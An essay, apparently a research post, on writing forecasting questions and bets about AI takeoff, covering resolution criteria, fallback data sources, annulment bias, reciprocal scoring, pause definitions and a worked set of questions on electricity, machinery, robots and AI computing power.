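The data-centre question is nearly useless because a "yes" is about as likely if the believer is right as if the sceptic is. A doubling of energy use would persuade almost anyone, but even the believer doesn't expect it so soon. The machinery question is much more useful because a "yes" is fairly likely if the believer is right and very unlikely if the sceptic is.

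In practice, the narrowing would probably be smaller. The example assumes that both people would interpret the answer in the same way, but participants in the METR pilot did not. A sceptic who attributed a machinery boom to rearmament would hardly change their view.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that AI's near-term economic effects did little to change the minds of either the worried group or the sceptics about catastrophe. Physical questions could still be informative about takeoff speed, because a question's score on one subject doesn't carry over to the other. A machinery boom, for example, could be strong evidence about takeoff speed but weak evidence about whether AI will kill people. The worried group would learn most from questions about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so a set of questions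 needs some that could change each side's mind.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) show one way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions, arranged so that the answer to one changes the probabilities of others. For a takeoff question, the interviewer could ask people on each side how they would divide their probability among the three views after a "yes" and after a "no". If someone gives the same numbers both times, the question needs a different threshold, deadline or data series before it opens.

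## Writing criteria that still work when the world changes drastically

A question that divides forecasters is of little use if nobody can resolve it. Questions about takeoff are especially at risk, because if the answer is "yes", statistical agencies, companies and governments may no longer work as they do now. Question writers have to plan for that possibility even if they think it unlikely.

### When the source goes silent or changes its figures

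In November 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled its October employment report after a government shutdown, the first time it had skipped one. According to Bloomberg's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025), the bureau had not surveyed households in October and couldn't do so afterwards. Forecasting questions about the October unemployment rate could therefore never be resolved.

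The usual protection is a ranked list of substitute sources, with a rule for when to move down the list. The rules of a prediction market on whether the bureau would stop publishing, copied on the site Struct, count a report as ended if the bureau misses three scheduled releases in a row and doesn't supply the data within 30 days of each. With an annual series, three missed releases would take three years, so a fixed date is better:

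> If the Energy Institute has not published world electricity generation for 2032 by the end of 2033, use the IEA's figures for both years of the comparison. If the IEA has not published by the end of 2034, use Ember's.

Each substitute source listed in a question makes annulment less likely but the answer harder to predict, because publishers measure slightly different things. If a question lists no substitutes, Metaculus staff try to replace an unavailable source with an equivalent one, and forecasters have to guess which one the staff will choose.

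A government may also hide its data. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in 2023, soon after the rate reached a record 21.3%. Statistics bureaus at various levels of the Chinese government had already dropped hundreds of other series, as Jennings, in *China investors vexed as economic data slips into information black hole*, reports. Gaps like this are not random. A government that was building robots for its army might stop publishing robot figures just as they began to surge. A question can allow for this by accepting outside estimates:

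> If a country stops publishing its output, the question resolves using the midpoint of the most recent independent estimate based on satellite images, trade records or electricity use.

The cost is precision. Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger data centre, for example, has an upper end about four times its lower end.

A publisher can change its definitions while continuing to publish the data. When the Energy Institute changed how it counts primary energy in 2025, it also moved biofuels from oil to renewables, according to DieselNet, which would have affected a question about oil use. The criteria should state what the quantity includes. A physical unit such as terawatt-hours of electricity leaves less room for redefinition than "energy" or "output", but it covers less of the economy.

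*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good example of planning for a strange redefinition. It gives the terms of a wager on US output per person, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. They agreed to count only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population. Without that clause, counting as many AI systems as there are Americans would halve output per person.

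### When the answer is off the scale or nobody counts it

Each end of a numeric question's range on Metaculus is open or closed. If the upper end is closed, forecasters can't give any probability to higher values. If it is open, they can, but all higher values count as the same answer. A question about the highest US core inflation in 2021 resolved as "more than 6.5%" because its range stopped there. Suppose a question on world electricity generation has an open upper end at 60,000 TWh. Each forecaster would get the same score whether the result was 61,000 or 600,000 TWh, even though the world would be very different in those two cases.

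A logarithmic range, in which each step multiplies the value by the same factor, can cover both. Suppose a range from 16,000 to 1,024,000 TWh, or six doublings, is divided into 200 steps. On an ordinary scale, each step would be 5,040 TWh, which is more than five years of normal growth. On a logarithmic scale, each step is 2.1%, which is about 670 TWh near the present level and 21,000 TWh at the top. Forecasters lose detail at the top, where they need it least. Many people find logarithmic scales harder to read, so the page should show the actual values next to the scale.

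Production might also move to places that no agency covers. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that deals with this directly. Karnofsky wins if, in some year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. As Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, explains, they will judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If AI systems were building things in space for purposes of their own, Caplan would count that production even if no official statistic did. A similar clause for physical output might read:

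> Count production anywhere, including at sea and in orbit, whether or not anyone sells it.

The drawback is that nobody publishes such a total, so someone has to estimate it. In this bet Caplan does, and he admits that he is judging a bet he is party to.

### Disputed triggers and the people who settle them

Many takeoff questions measure time from the arrival of AGI, and the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how hard it is to use AGI as a trigger. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024, journalists reported that the companies had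 agreed on a different test, whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, the companies dropped the trigger, and OpenAI now makes its payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

A profit figure is easy to check, but a company could reach it with products far short of AGI or build AGI and earn little from it. A panel can judge the real question but might disagree with the next panel. A fixed date is certain but has nothing to do with what AI can do. For a forecasting question, a combination works better:

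> AGI arrives on the day an AI system first passes the named test. If nobody has run the test for 12 months, the panel decides whether AI meets the written definition and, if so, the date it first did.

Metaculus uses panels, which it calls Resolution Councils, for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The main drawback of a panel is its discretion. Forecasters have to predict what the panel will think as well as what will happen, and a panel of AI enthusiasts might recognise AGI years before a panel of sceptics would. Question writers can limit this discretion by naming members from both camps, letting the panel decide only what the written rules leave open, and publishing worked examples of how it should decide. Panels also take time. Under its question-writing guidance, Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes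 to resolve, and doesn't let authors resolve their own.

The panel should be chosen before any dispute arises. In 2016, two forum users bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that by then it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as "selling" or as a restaurant, and the two had to find an arbiter. The bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's also names no arbiter in advance. The two sides will choose a neutral one only if they need one, and by then each will know which candidates favor its side.

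Finally, the people who should settle a question might die, or the platform might shut down. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky names three substitute judges in order. If either man dies before the bet is settled, neither side pays, but a substitute still declares a winner. A question on a platform can name a university or foundation as the judge of last resort. These provisions don't help if a catastrophe kills everyone, so every forecast of this kind assumes that someone survives to score it. Questions should state that assumption, as Metaculus's series on the world five years after AGI does.

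### How annulment biases a forecast

Annulling a question gives forecasters a reason to ignore the worlds in which it would be annulled, even though nobody gains or loses points. Suppose a question asks whether fast takeoff will happen, and the chance is 20%. Fast takeoff would make the question impossible to settle half the time, but without it the question can always be settled. Out of 100 worlds, the question then resolves "no" in 80, resolves "yes" in 10 and is annulled in 10. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore 10/90, or about 11%, even for someone who correctly thinks that fast takeoff has a 20% chance.

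In general, if p is the probability of a fast takeoff, v the share of fast-takeoff worlds that void the question and w the share of other worlds that do, the best forecast is

q = p(1 − v) / [p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

| Fast-takeoff worlds that void the question | Other worlds that void it | Best forecast when p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% |
| 90% | 8% | 3% |

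If the two rates are equal, there is no bias. The danger is that a question works well in ordinary times but fails in the worlds it is about.

Resolving unclear cases as "no" would make this worse, because the best forecast in the example would fall to 10%. Resolving them as "yes" would give the right figure of 20% here, but would also count a war that shut down the statistical agencies as a takeoff. A better remedy is to ask a second question about whether the first will be annulled. If forecasters put the chance of annulment at 10%, and nearly all of that comes from fast takeoff, a reader can recover the original probability as 0.9 × 11% + 10% = 20%.

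*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. For 1,499 questions written by the paper's own AI system, it estimates a rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.1–8.4%. The estimate is based on a sample of 100 questions that an expert checked by hand, three of which should have been annulled. All three lacked data, one because a US government shutdown had stopped collection and two because the permitted sources never published the figures needed.

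These rates probably understate the problem for questions about takeoff. The AI-written questions covered less than three months of late 2025, and neither figure shows how the rate changes during upheaval. Having AI resolve the questions would not remove the problem either, at least with the models Bosse and colleagues used. Their resolver gave a definite answer to two of the three questions it should have annulled.

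### Settling sooner

One way to avoid annulment is to settle a question before its source can fail. In the bet on US growth, MacAskill's side wins as soon as any official release shows output per person at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. If the figure for the second quarter of 2030 meets this condition, the bet ends in 2030, and later revisions can't reopen it. Moll's side can't win until the first figure for the end of 2033 appears in early 2034.

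When a bet can settle early, each quarter is another chance for a false "yes". This bet covers about 30 quarters, so if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the total risk would be about 3%. The terms therefore include a rule for close calls. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bet waits for the third official estimate for that quarter. This rule is sensible, but a quarter may have no third estimate, as happened with the third quarter of 2025 because of the government shutdown. "The latest estimate published within six months" would be safer. Early settlement also reduces the points forecasters can earn on Metaculus, which awards them only for the time before the answer was known.

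Question writers can go further by replacing a distant question with a near-term stand-in that resolves while institutions still work normally. For example, they could ask whether machine-tool orders will pass a set level in 2028 instead of whether machinery output will double by 2040, which would give forecasters feedback in two years. But a stand-in is useful only to the extent that it predicts the distant outcome, and forecasters may disagree about how well it does that as much as they disagree about the outcome itself.

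Paired conditional questions let forecasters predict an outcome separately for each answer to another question. On Metaculus, a "parent" question might ask whether AGI will arrive by 2032, and a "child" question whether electricity generation will double by 2040. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves "yes" and another if it resolves "no". Metaculus later annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't happen. This doesn't introduce bias, because each forecast was explicitly about one branch. However, half the forecasts are never scored, and a dispute over whether AGI had arrived would spoil both branches.

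Readers can also easily misread a conditional pair as showing cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. Governments were more likely to require masks where many people were dying, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they were sure that masks save lives.

### Barnett's bets

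In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made two bets on explosive growth, one with Ted Sanders and one with Caplan. Barnett wins the bet with Caplan if, by 1 January 2043, world output in any year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. He wins the bet with Sanders if either world output or world primary energy consumption meets this condition. The table compares these bets with the two described earlier. "Believer" means the person betting on drastic change.

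| Bet | What the believer needs | Believer's stake | Sceptic's stake | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett–Sanders | World output or primary energy above 130% of its earlier peak by 2043 | $1,000 of a share index fund | $4,000 of the fund | 20% |
| Barnett–Caplan | World output above 130% of its earlier peak by 2043 | $500 of the S&P 500 share index | $2,000 of the index | 20% |
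| Karnofsky–Caplan | World output at least 4 times, or at most half, its 2024 level by the end of 2044 | $1,000, adjusted for inflation | $5,000, adjusted for inflation | 17% |
| MacAskill and others–Moll and Ho | US output per person at least 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033 | $60,000, adjusted for inflation | $240,000, adjusted for inflation | 20% |

The 130% test is very demanding. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy with ordinary saving grows by about 26% a year. If world output grew at that rate, the world would change drastically, but Barnett would still lose. Karnofsky would win after six years of such growth, because his bet measures the total rise since 2024 rather than the fastest single year. Someone who thinks an industrial explosion is likely could therefore take Karnofsky's side of his bet and decline Barnett's.

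The energy clause protects Barnett if official statistics miss most of the growth in output. It can only help him, so the bet with Caplan, which lacks the clause, is slightly worse for Barnett at the same odds. But the clause is hard to satisfy. Energy use rose by about 10 EJ in 2025, to just over 600 EJ by the Energy Institute's count, and from that level it would have to rise by more than 180 EJ in one year.

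If the bet uses the Energy Institute's figures, the 2025 accounting change also made the clause less favourable to Barnett. Suppose world electricity generation doubled within a year and all the new electricity was solar. The rise in primary energy would have won Barnett the bet under the old method, but would fall well short under the present one.

The terms of the second bet, which Caplan sets out in *Explosive Growth Bet*, also leave some gaps. They don't specify whose figures for world output to use, how to convert currencies, or whether growth in 2042 counts if the figures come out after the deadline. These gaps would matter only in a close case, but a one-line rule would have closed each of them.

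### What the winnings are worth

Barnett risks one unit to win four, so he breaks even if 4p = 1 − p, or p = 20%. This assumes that money is worth the same to him whoever wins. If explosive growth makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will probably matter less. If each unit he wins in a fast-growth world is worth k times as much to him as a unit in an ordinary world, he breaks even at

p = 1/(1 + 4k)

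The break-even probability is 50% with k = 1/4 and 71% with k = 1/10, so Barnett could believe that explosive growth has a 40% chance and still sensibly refuse odds of four to one. The same discount makes the bet more attractive to a sceptic, because any money he paid out would have lost most of its value to him. If k = 1/4 for both, Caplan should accept even if he thinks the chance is 45%. The odds of a bet are therefore a poor guide to what either person believes.

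The parties tied the stakes to shares to reduce this problem because, according to Caplan, $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Suppose a dollar is worth a quarter as much to Barnett after explosive growth, but the share index is four times as high in real terms as it would otherwise be. The two effects cancel, and the break-even probability returns to 20%. Nobody knows whether share prices would rise that much. The most valuable companies might be private or foreign, or governments might tax away the gains.

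The other two bets adjust for inflation, which keeps the purchasing power of the stakes constant but doesn't account for the winner being richer. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks, so his own wealth matters less. But money for AI safety might be worth much less after a takeoff.

If the sceptic pays the believer in advance, k drops out of the calculation. Under Kokotajlo's preferred terms, he would receive $10,000 now and repay $20,000 in 2028 if there is no AGI. He would spend the money now and repay it only if the world is still ordinary, so, ignoring interest, he would break even at a 50% chance of AGI. The sceptic takes the risk that Kokotajlo won't repay.

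A forecasting platform avoids most of these problems because its points aren't money. On the Metaculus question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85% chance as of September 2025, which leaves Barnett 15%, below his break-even point. But if the forecasters expect the question to be voided in half of all fast-growth worlds, the annulment bias formula implies a true probability of 26%, which is above that point.

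### Rewarding forecasters before the outcome

A question that closes in 2043 gives forecasters little reason to work hard on it now. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues propose, lets organisers reward them much sooner. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

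The researchers tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who predicted ten outcomes about four weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. A random third could win a prize for accuracy, and another third could win one for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The rest could win only through a lottery. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where zero is the lottery group's average and lower is better.

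| Basis of the prize | Error in the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The reciprocal group did as well as the group paid for accuracy on the main measure and slightly worse on the other, where the difference was statistically significant. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but the evidence covers only ordinary questions about the following month.

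Karger and colleagues describe several ways this method could fail. Everyone could agree on a lazy answer, such as zero, and still collect the prize. Two friends in different groups could collude. A forecaster could leave out something that only they know, because they expect the other group not to have allowed for it. Large groups reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. The researchers also suggest anonymous groups and extra prizes for good written reasoning.

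The most important objection for takeoff is that forecasters may expect the other group to be biased. Karger and colleagues reply that the other group has a strong track record, so assuming bias is a losing strategy. But nobody has a track record of forecasting explosive growth. In the METR pilot, the experts' probabilities for extreme events were more than 30 times the superforecasters'. Whatever they believed, people paid to match the superforecasters would have to give very low probabilities, and people paid to match the experts much higher ones, so the choice of reference group would largely decide the result. Asking people to predict both groups' forecasts would be better, because it would at least show how well each side understands the other.

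Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the second group with a later forecaster. People forecast one after another, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecaster has seen the most information, so the market uses their forecast r in place of the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives

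r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]

The last few people receive a flat fee, since they might otherwise try to influence the final forecast. If the final forecast is 30%, someone who moved the market from 10% to 25% earns 0.15, while someone who moved it from 10% to 60% loses 0.03.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start with the same prior beliefs and that their evidence is independent once the true answer is given. Neither assumption fits the takeoff debate, where people start with different beliefs and read much of the same material. The researchers also note that such methods have been tested only a few times, with mixed results.

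*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring for existential risks. Takeoff questions could also combine the two. Forecasters would earn most of their reward from stand-in questions that resolve within a few years, and a smaller part from predicting other forecasters' long-range answers. Real outcomes would then correct at least some of the errors that all the forecasters share.

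### Allowing for a deliberate pause

Barnett's argument for explosive growth includes the condition "unless we coordinate to deliberately slow AI-driven growth", but the bet terms Caplan quotes don't. If governments stopped AI development until 2043, Barnett would lose both bets even if he was right about what AI could do.

The obvious remedy is to annul the question if there is a pause, but that introduces a new bias. Suppose that by the deadline AI could cause explosive growth in 30% of possible worlds. Governments pause in half of those worlds, because they see what is coming, and in 5% of the others. Explosive growth then happens in 15% of all worlds. If a pause voids the question, the best forecast is

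0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 18%

Both figures differ from the 30% chance of explosive growth if governments never paused. As with mask mandates, the decision to pause is evidence about the danger, so excluding worlds with a pause also excludes many of the worlds with the most powerful AI.

No resolvable question can measure the 30% directly, because nobody will observe what would have happened without the pause. Reciprocal scoring could work because it doesn't need an outcome. Ordinary scoring works better if the main question resolves normally and a separate question covers whether a pause will happen. A conditional pair can then link the two. If the main question resolves "no" after a pause, readers will know not to count it as strong evidence for the no-takeoff view.

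Another option is to extend the deadline by the length of any pause, so that a two-year pause moves a 2035 deadline to 2037. This works well for a short, complete halt, but less well if companies keep building data centres during the pause, because growth afterwards could be faster than it would have been without one. The question also needs a fixed final date, or a permanent pause would keep it open forever.

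All these options need a definition of a pause, and a loose one would undermine the question. Caplan's main reason for doubting explosive growth is political. He points out that building permits can take a decade and that regulation has held back nuclear power for generations. If every rule that slowed growth counted as a pause, Caplan's strongest argument could never win him the bet. The definition should therefore cover only direct limits on AI:

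> A pause is any period of at least 12 months in which laws or a public agreement forbid the owners of at least half the world's AI computing power from training more capable models. Building permits, safety tests, export controls and lawsuits do not count.

The thresholds of 12 months and half the world's computing power are judgement calls. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the US, so a pause by the US alone would probably count, even if Chinese companies carried on. A threshold of 80% would exclude that case, but it might also exclude an agreement that stopped every leading company and left out many smaller chip owners.

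## A worked set of questions

A platform could post the six questions below in 2027. They cover US electricity generation, world primary energy, AI computing power, US machinery output, industrial robots, and whether machinery or electricity speeds up first. They leave out data-centre electricity because published estimates differ too much. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) gives the Energy Institute's figure for 2025 as 788 TWh, while the IEA's is 485 TWh.

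### Two questions in full

The first question is whether US electricity generation over 12 months will rise at least 8% above its previous peak by the end of 2034. The source is EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), which covers each month about eight weeks after the month ends. "The panel" means a group of judges the platform names before the question opens.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Net electricity generation in the US by all sectors, in TWh, added up over 12 consecutive months. Small rooftop solar installations do not count. |
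| Threshold | The total is at least 1.08 times the highest 12-month total that ended at least 12 months earlier. |
| Dates | The question opens on 1 March 2027 and covers 12-month periods ending between June 2027 and December 2034. It resolves "yes" as soon as one of them passes the threshold, and otherwise "no" once the figures for December 2034 are out. |
| Source | The table of net generation for all sectors in *Electric Power Monthly*. |
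| Fallback | If the EIA has not published a month's figure within a year, use the IEA's figures for both totals. If the IEA has none, the panel estimates both totals from grid operators' data. |
| Data vintage | Both totals come from the first release that covers the whole period. If their ratio is between 1.075 and 1.085, the release a year later decides. |
| Annulment | The platform annuls the question only if the panel cannot tell by the end of 2036 whether generation passed the threshold. A war, a recession or a pause in AI development is not a reason to annul. |

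The threshold requires generation to set a record and to grow by at least 8% within a year, because the highest earlier total can't be lower than the total one year before. The grid operators are the last-resort source because the IEA probably gets its American figures from the US government, so those two sources could fail together.

Ordinary growth is far below 8%. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, puts generation at 4,425 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 4,539 TWh in 2026 (up 2.6%) and 4,595 TWh in 2027 (up 1.2%). These forecasts can be wrong by a percentage point or two. In January, EIA (2026) expected power-sector generation to grow by 1.1% in 2026, but by November it expected 2.7%. Growth of 8% from the 2026 forecast would require about 360 TWh of extra generation in one year. In the January forecast, large solar plants, the fastest-growing source, added 134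 TWh over two years.

A single month would be a poor basis for this question. Generation in August 2026 was 6.8% higher than a year before, mostly because of warmer weather, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). One such month adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the growth of a 12-month total. Sales to industrial customers fell by 1.5% that August while sales to homes rose by 7.9%, so the increase did not indicate an industrial boom. If the question resolves "yes", the same breakdown by customer would help explain why.

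The second question is whether US machinery output over 12 months will rise at least 20% above its previous peak by the end of 2034.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | The Federal Reserve's production index for machinery (industry code 333), seasonally adjusted and averaged over 12 consecutive months. The index has no physical unit, so only ratios count. |
| Threshold | The average is at least 1.20 times the highest 12-month average that ended at least 12 months earlier. |
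| Dates | The question opens on 1 March 2027 and covers 12-month periods ending between June 2027 and December 2034. It resolves "yes" as soon as one of them passes the threshold, and otherwise "no" once the sixth estimate for December 2034 is out. |
| Source | The Federal Reserve's monthly release on industrial production. |
| Fallback | If the Federal Reserve has not published a month's figure within a year, use the US Census Bureau's figures for machinery shipments, divided by the official producer price index for machinery, for both averages. |
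| Data vintage | Both averages come from the release with the sixth estimate for the last month of the period. |
| Annulment | The platform annuls the question only if the panel cannot tell by the end of 2036 whether output passed the threshold. A war, a recession or a pause in AI development is not a reason to annul. |

The question uses the sixth estimate because early ones are incomplete. The Federal Reserve has about 78% of its source data when it first publishes a month's figure, and 98% by the fifth and sixth estimates. The fallback applies only after a year so that a short interruption doesn't trigger it. After the government shutdown of late 2025, for example, the Federal Reserve published the October and November figures together on 23 December.

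Machinery output fell by 4.7% during 2023 and by 3.6% during 2024, then rose by 3.7% during 2025 and by 6.9% over the year to September 2026 (all figures predate the November revision). The threshold has to be well above such swings, but an ordinary boom could still reach 20%. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, output would rise by 20% if firms wanted their stock of machines to grow by 5.6% a year instead of 3%.

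A platform could post the same question about world machinery output, which is a better test of an industrial explosion but has no monthly figures.

### The other four

| Question | Latest baseline | Source, then fallback | Special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will world primary energy in any calendar year from 2028 to 2034 be at least 8% above the highest earlier year? | just over 600 EJ in 2025, up 1.7% | Energy Institute, first edition covering the year; then the IEA for both years | Use the accounting method of the 2026 edition. |
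| Will AI chips delivered in 2031 have at least 12 times the computing power of those delivered in the highest year up to 2027? | computing power sold per quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI, last edition of 2032; then the panel, using company reports | Count in H100-equivalents, with the same chip designers in both years. |
| Will factories install at least 2 million industrial robots in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034? | just over 600,000 in 2025 | IFR, first release covering the year; then the panel, using national robot associations | Use the IFR's 2026 definition of an industrial robot. |
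| Which will first rise 10% above its previous peak, US machinery output or US electricity generation? | machinery up 6.9% over the year to September 2026; generation forecast to grow 2.6% in 2026 | as in the two full questions | Offer "neither by the end of 2034" as a third answer. |

All four questions open on 1 March 2027. The platform annuls one only if the panel cannot determine the answer within two years of the last date the question covers.

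The energy threshold is hard to reach because the Energy Institute counts solar power as the electricity it generates. A rise of 8% is about 48 EJ. If all of it came from solar panels, they would have to generate roughly 13,000 TWh more than the year before, which is over 40% of the electricity the world generates now.

The computing question keeps the list of chip designers fixed because Epoch AI may add others, which could raise the total without any extra production.

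If robot installations keep growing after 2029 at the rate the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecasts until then, they will reach about 1.1 million in 2034. Chinese policy could push the number higher without a takeoff. According to the IFR's *Press Releases*, China's plan for 2026–2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial system.

In the last question, "first" should refer to the end of the 12-month period, not the day of publication, because machinery figures come out about six weeks before electricity figures for the same month. If both series pass in the same period, the one with the larger rise counts as first.

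### How likely is a "yes" under each view?

The probabilities in this table are the author's own, not a model's output, and are for illustration only. They are conditional on AGI arriving in early 2030 and governments not pausing AI development. For the last question, "yes" means machinery comes first.

| Question | Slow takeoff | Software-led fast takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity | 50%: new factories need power, but grids expand slowly | 40%: demand outside data centres surges only after AGI, leaving less time to build | 2%: growth would have to triple |
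| World primary energy | 20%: much of the new supply would be solar, which adds little to the total | 20%: solar has the same effect, though new techniques might speed up building | 1%: ordinary growth is under 2% a year |
| AI computing power | 60%: rising AI revenue pays for more chips | 60%: companies buy heavily in the race to AGI | 15%: a long boom or much better chips could be enough |
| US machinery | 60%: firms start equipping new factories before AGI | 50%: the surge could come late or happen abroad | 4%: rearmament or a strong investment boom could cause it |
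| Industrial robots | 50%: demand grows early, but many buyers may prefer humanoids that the IFR leaves out | 40%: few extra orders before AGI, then shortages of parts | 4%: Chinese policy might push installations far above trend |
| Machinery before electricity | 60%: toolmakers can expand faster than power companies | 50%: the order is the same, with less time for either to pass | 12%: machinery output is volatile |

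Someone who expects AGI in 2034 should move the probabilities in both takeoff columns much closer to those in the no-takeoff column, because a takeoff that starts near the deadline would look like no takeoff in most of these series. The computing question distinguishes least between the views, since a "yes" is only four times as likely under either takeoff view as under no takeoff.

### Updating on two answers

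A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an answer should change their mind. They multiply each view's prior odds by the probability of the answer under that view, then divide each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of slow takeoff, 20% of software-led takeoff and 50% of no takeoff, or odds of 3 : 2 : 5. The machinery and electricity questions then both resolve "yes". If the two answers are independent under each view, the calculation goes like this:

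| Step | Slow takeoff | Software-led fast takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of "yes" on machinery | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Odds after machinery (row 1 × row 2) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Probability after machinery (row 3 ÷ 3.00) | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Chance of "yes" on electricity | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Odds after both (row 3 × row 5) | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
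| Probability after both (row 6 ÷ 1.304) | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |

The forecaster started with even odds of a takeoff and now puts them at 325 to 1 in favour. This is far too confident, because the two answers are not independent. If machinery output jumped by 20% without a takeoff, something unusual must have caused it, such as rearmament or an enormous public investment programme, and the same cause would probably raise electricity use too.

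The second answer should therefore use the chance that the electricity question resolves "yes" given that the machinery question already has. For illustration, the author again sets these chances at 75%, 70% and 35%.

| Step | Slow takeoff | Software-led fast takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds after machinery | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "yes" on electricity, given "yes" on machinery | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
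| Odds after both (row 1 × row 2) | 1.35 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Probability after both (row 3 ÷ 2.12) | 63.7% | 33.0% | 3.3% |

The odds for takeoff are now 29 to 1, and the chance of no takeoff is ten times as high as in the first calculation. The odds were 14 to 1 after the machinery answer, so the electricity answer doubles them. In the first calculation, which treated the two answers as independent, the electricity answer multiplied the odds by 23.

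The error grows with each added question. If all six resolved "yes" and someone treated them as independent, the evidence would seem to favour slow takeoff over no takeoff by almost 2 million to 1. Six economic statistics can't justify that much confidence, especially when one of the questions partly repeats another.

A platform can measure the correlation by asking about both series in one question, with four answers: both pass, only machinery passes, only electricity passes, or neither does. The forecasts have to be consistent with each other. If there is no takeoff, electricity has a 2% chance of passing and machinery has a 4% chance, so the chance that electricity passes given that machinery does can't be above 50%. The 35% used here implies a 1.4% chance that both pass and a 0.6% chance that only electricity does.

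### Before the physical effects begin

All six questions have the same blind spot. Suppose it is the end of 2030, AGI arrived early in the year, and machinery output has not passed its threshold. The author's illustrative chances that it would have passed by then are 35% under slow takeoff, 5% under software-led takeoff and 3% under no takeoff. The forecaster's odds become

3 × 0.65 : 2 × 0.95 : 5 × 0.97 = 1.95 : 1.90 : 4.85

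or about 22%, 22% and 56%. Slow takeoff has become less likely, but the ratio of software-led takeoff to no takeoff has barely moved, from 0.40 to 0.39. The other physical questions would add almost nothing, since both views predict much the same for them at that stage.

To separate the two views at that stage, the platform has to ask about AI research itself:

> Will METR publish, by 30 June 2031, a central estimate that AI progress at some company ran at least five times as fast over three months as its average in 2024 and 2025, with AI responsible for most of the speed-up?

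METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about twice the historical rate, so the threshold leaves room for a moderate speed-up that never turns into a takeoff. The part about AI's own contribution matters because companies are also getting more chips, which can speed up progress even if people still do all the research. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

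Suppose the chance of a "yes" is 15% under slow takeoff, 75% under software-led takeoff and 2% under no takeoff. If the question resolves "yes", the odds from the end of 2030 become

1.95 × 0.15 : 1.90 × 0.75 : 4.85 × 0.02 = 0.29 : 1.43 : 0.10

or about 16%, 79% and 5%. After a "no", they would be 24%, 7% and 69%. This one answer separates software-led takeoff from no takeoff far better than all the physical questions could at that date.

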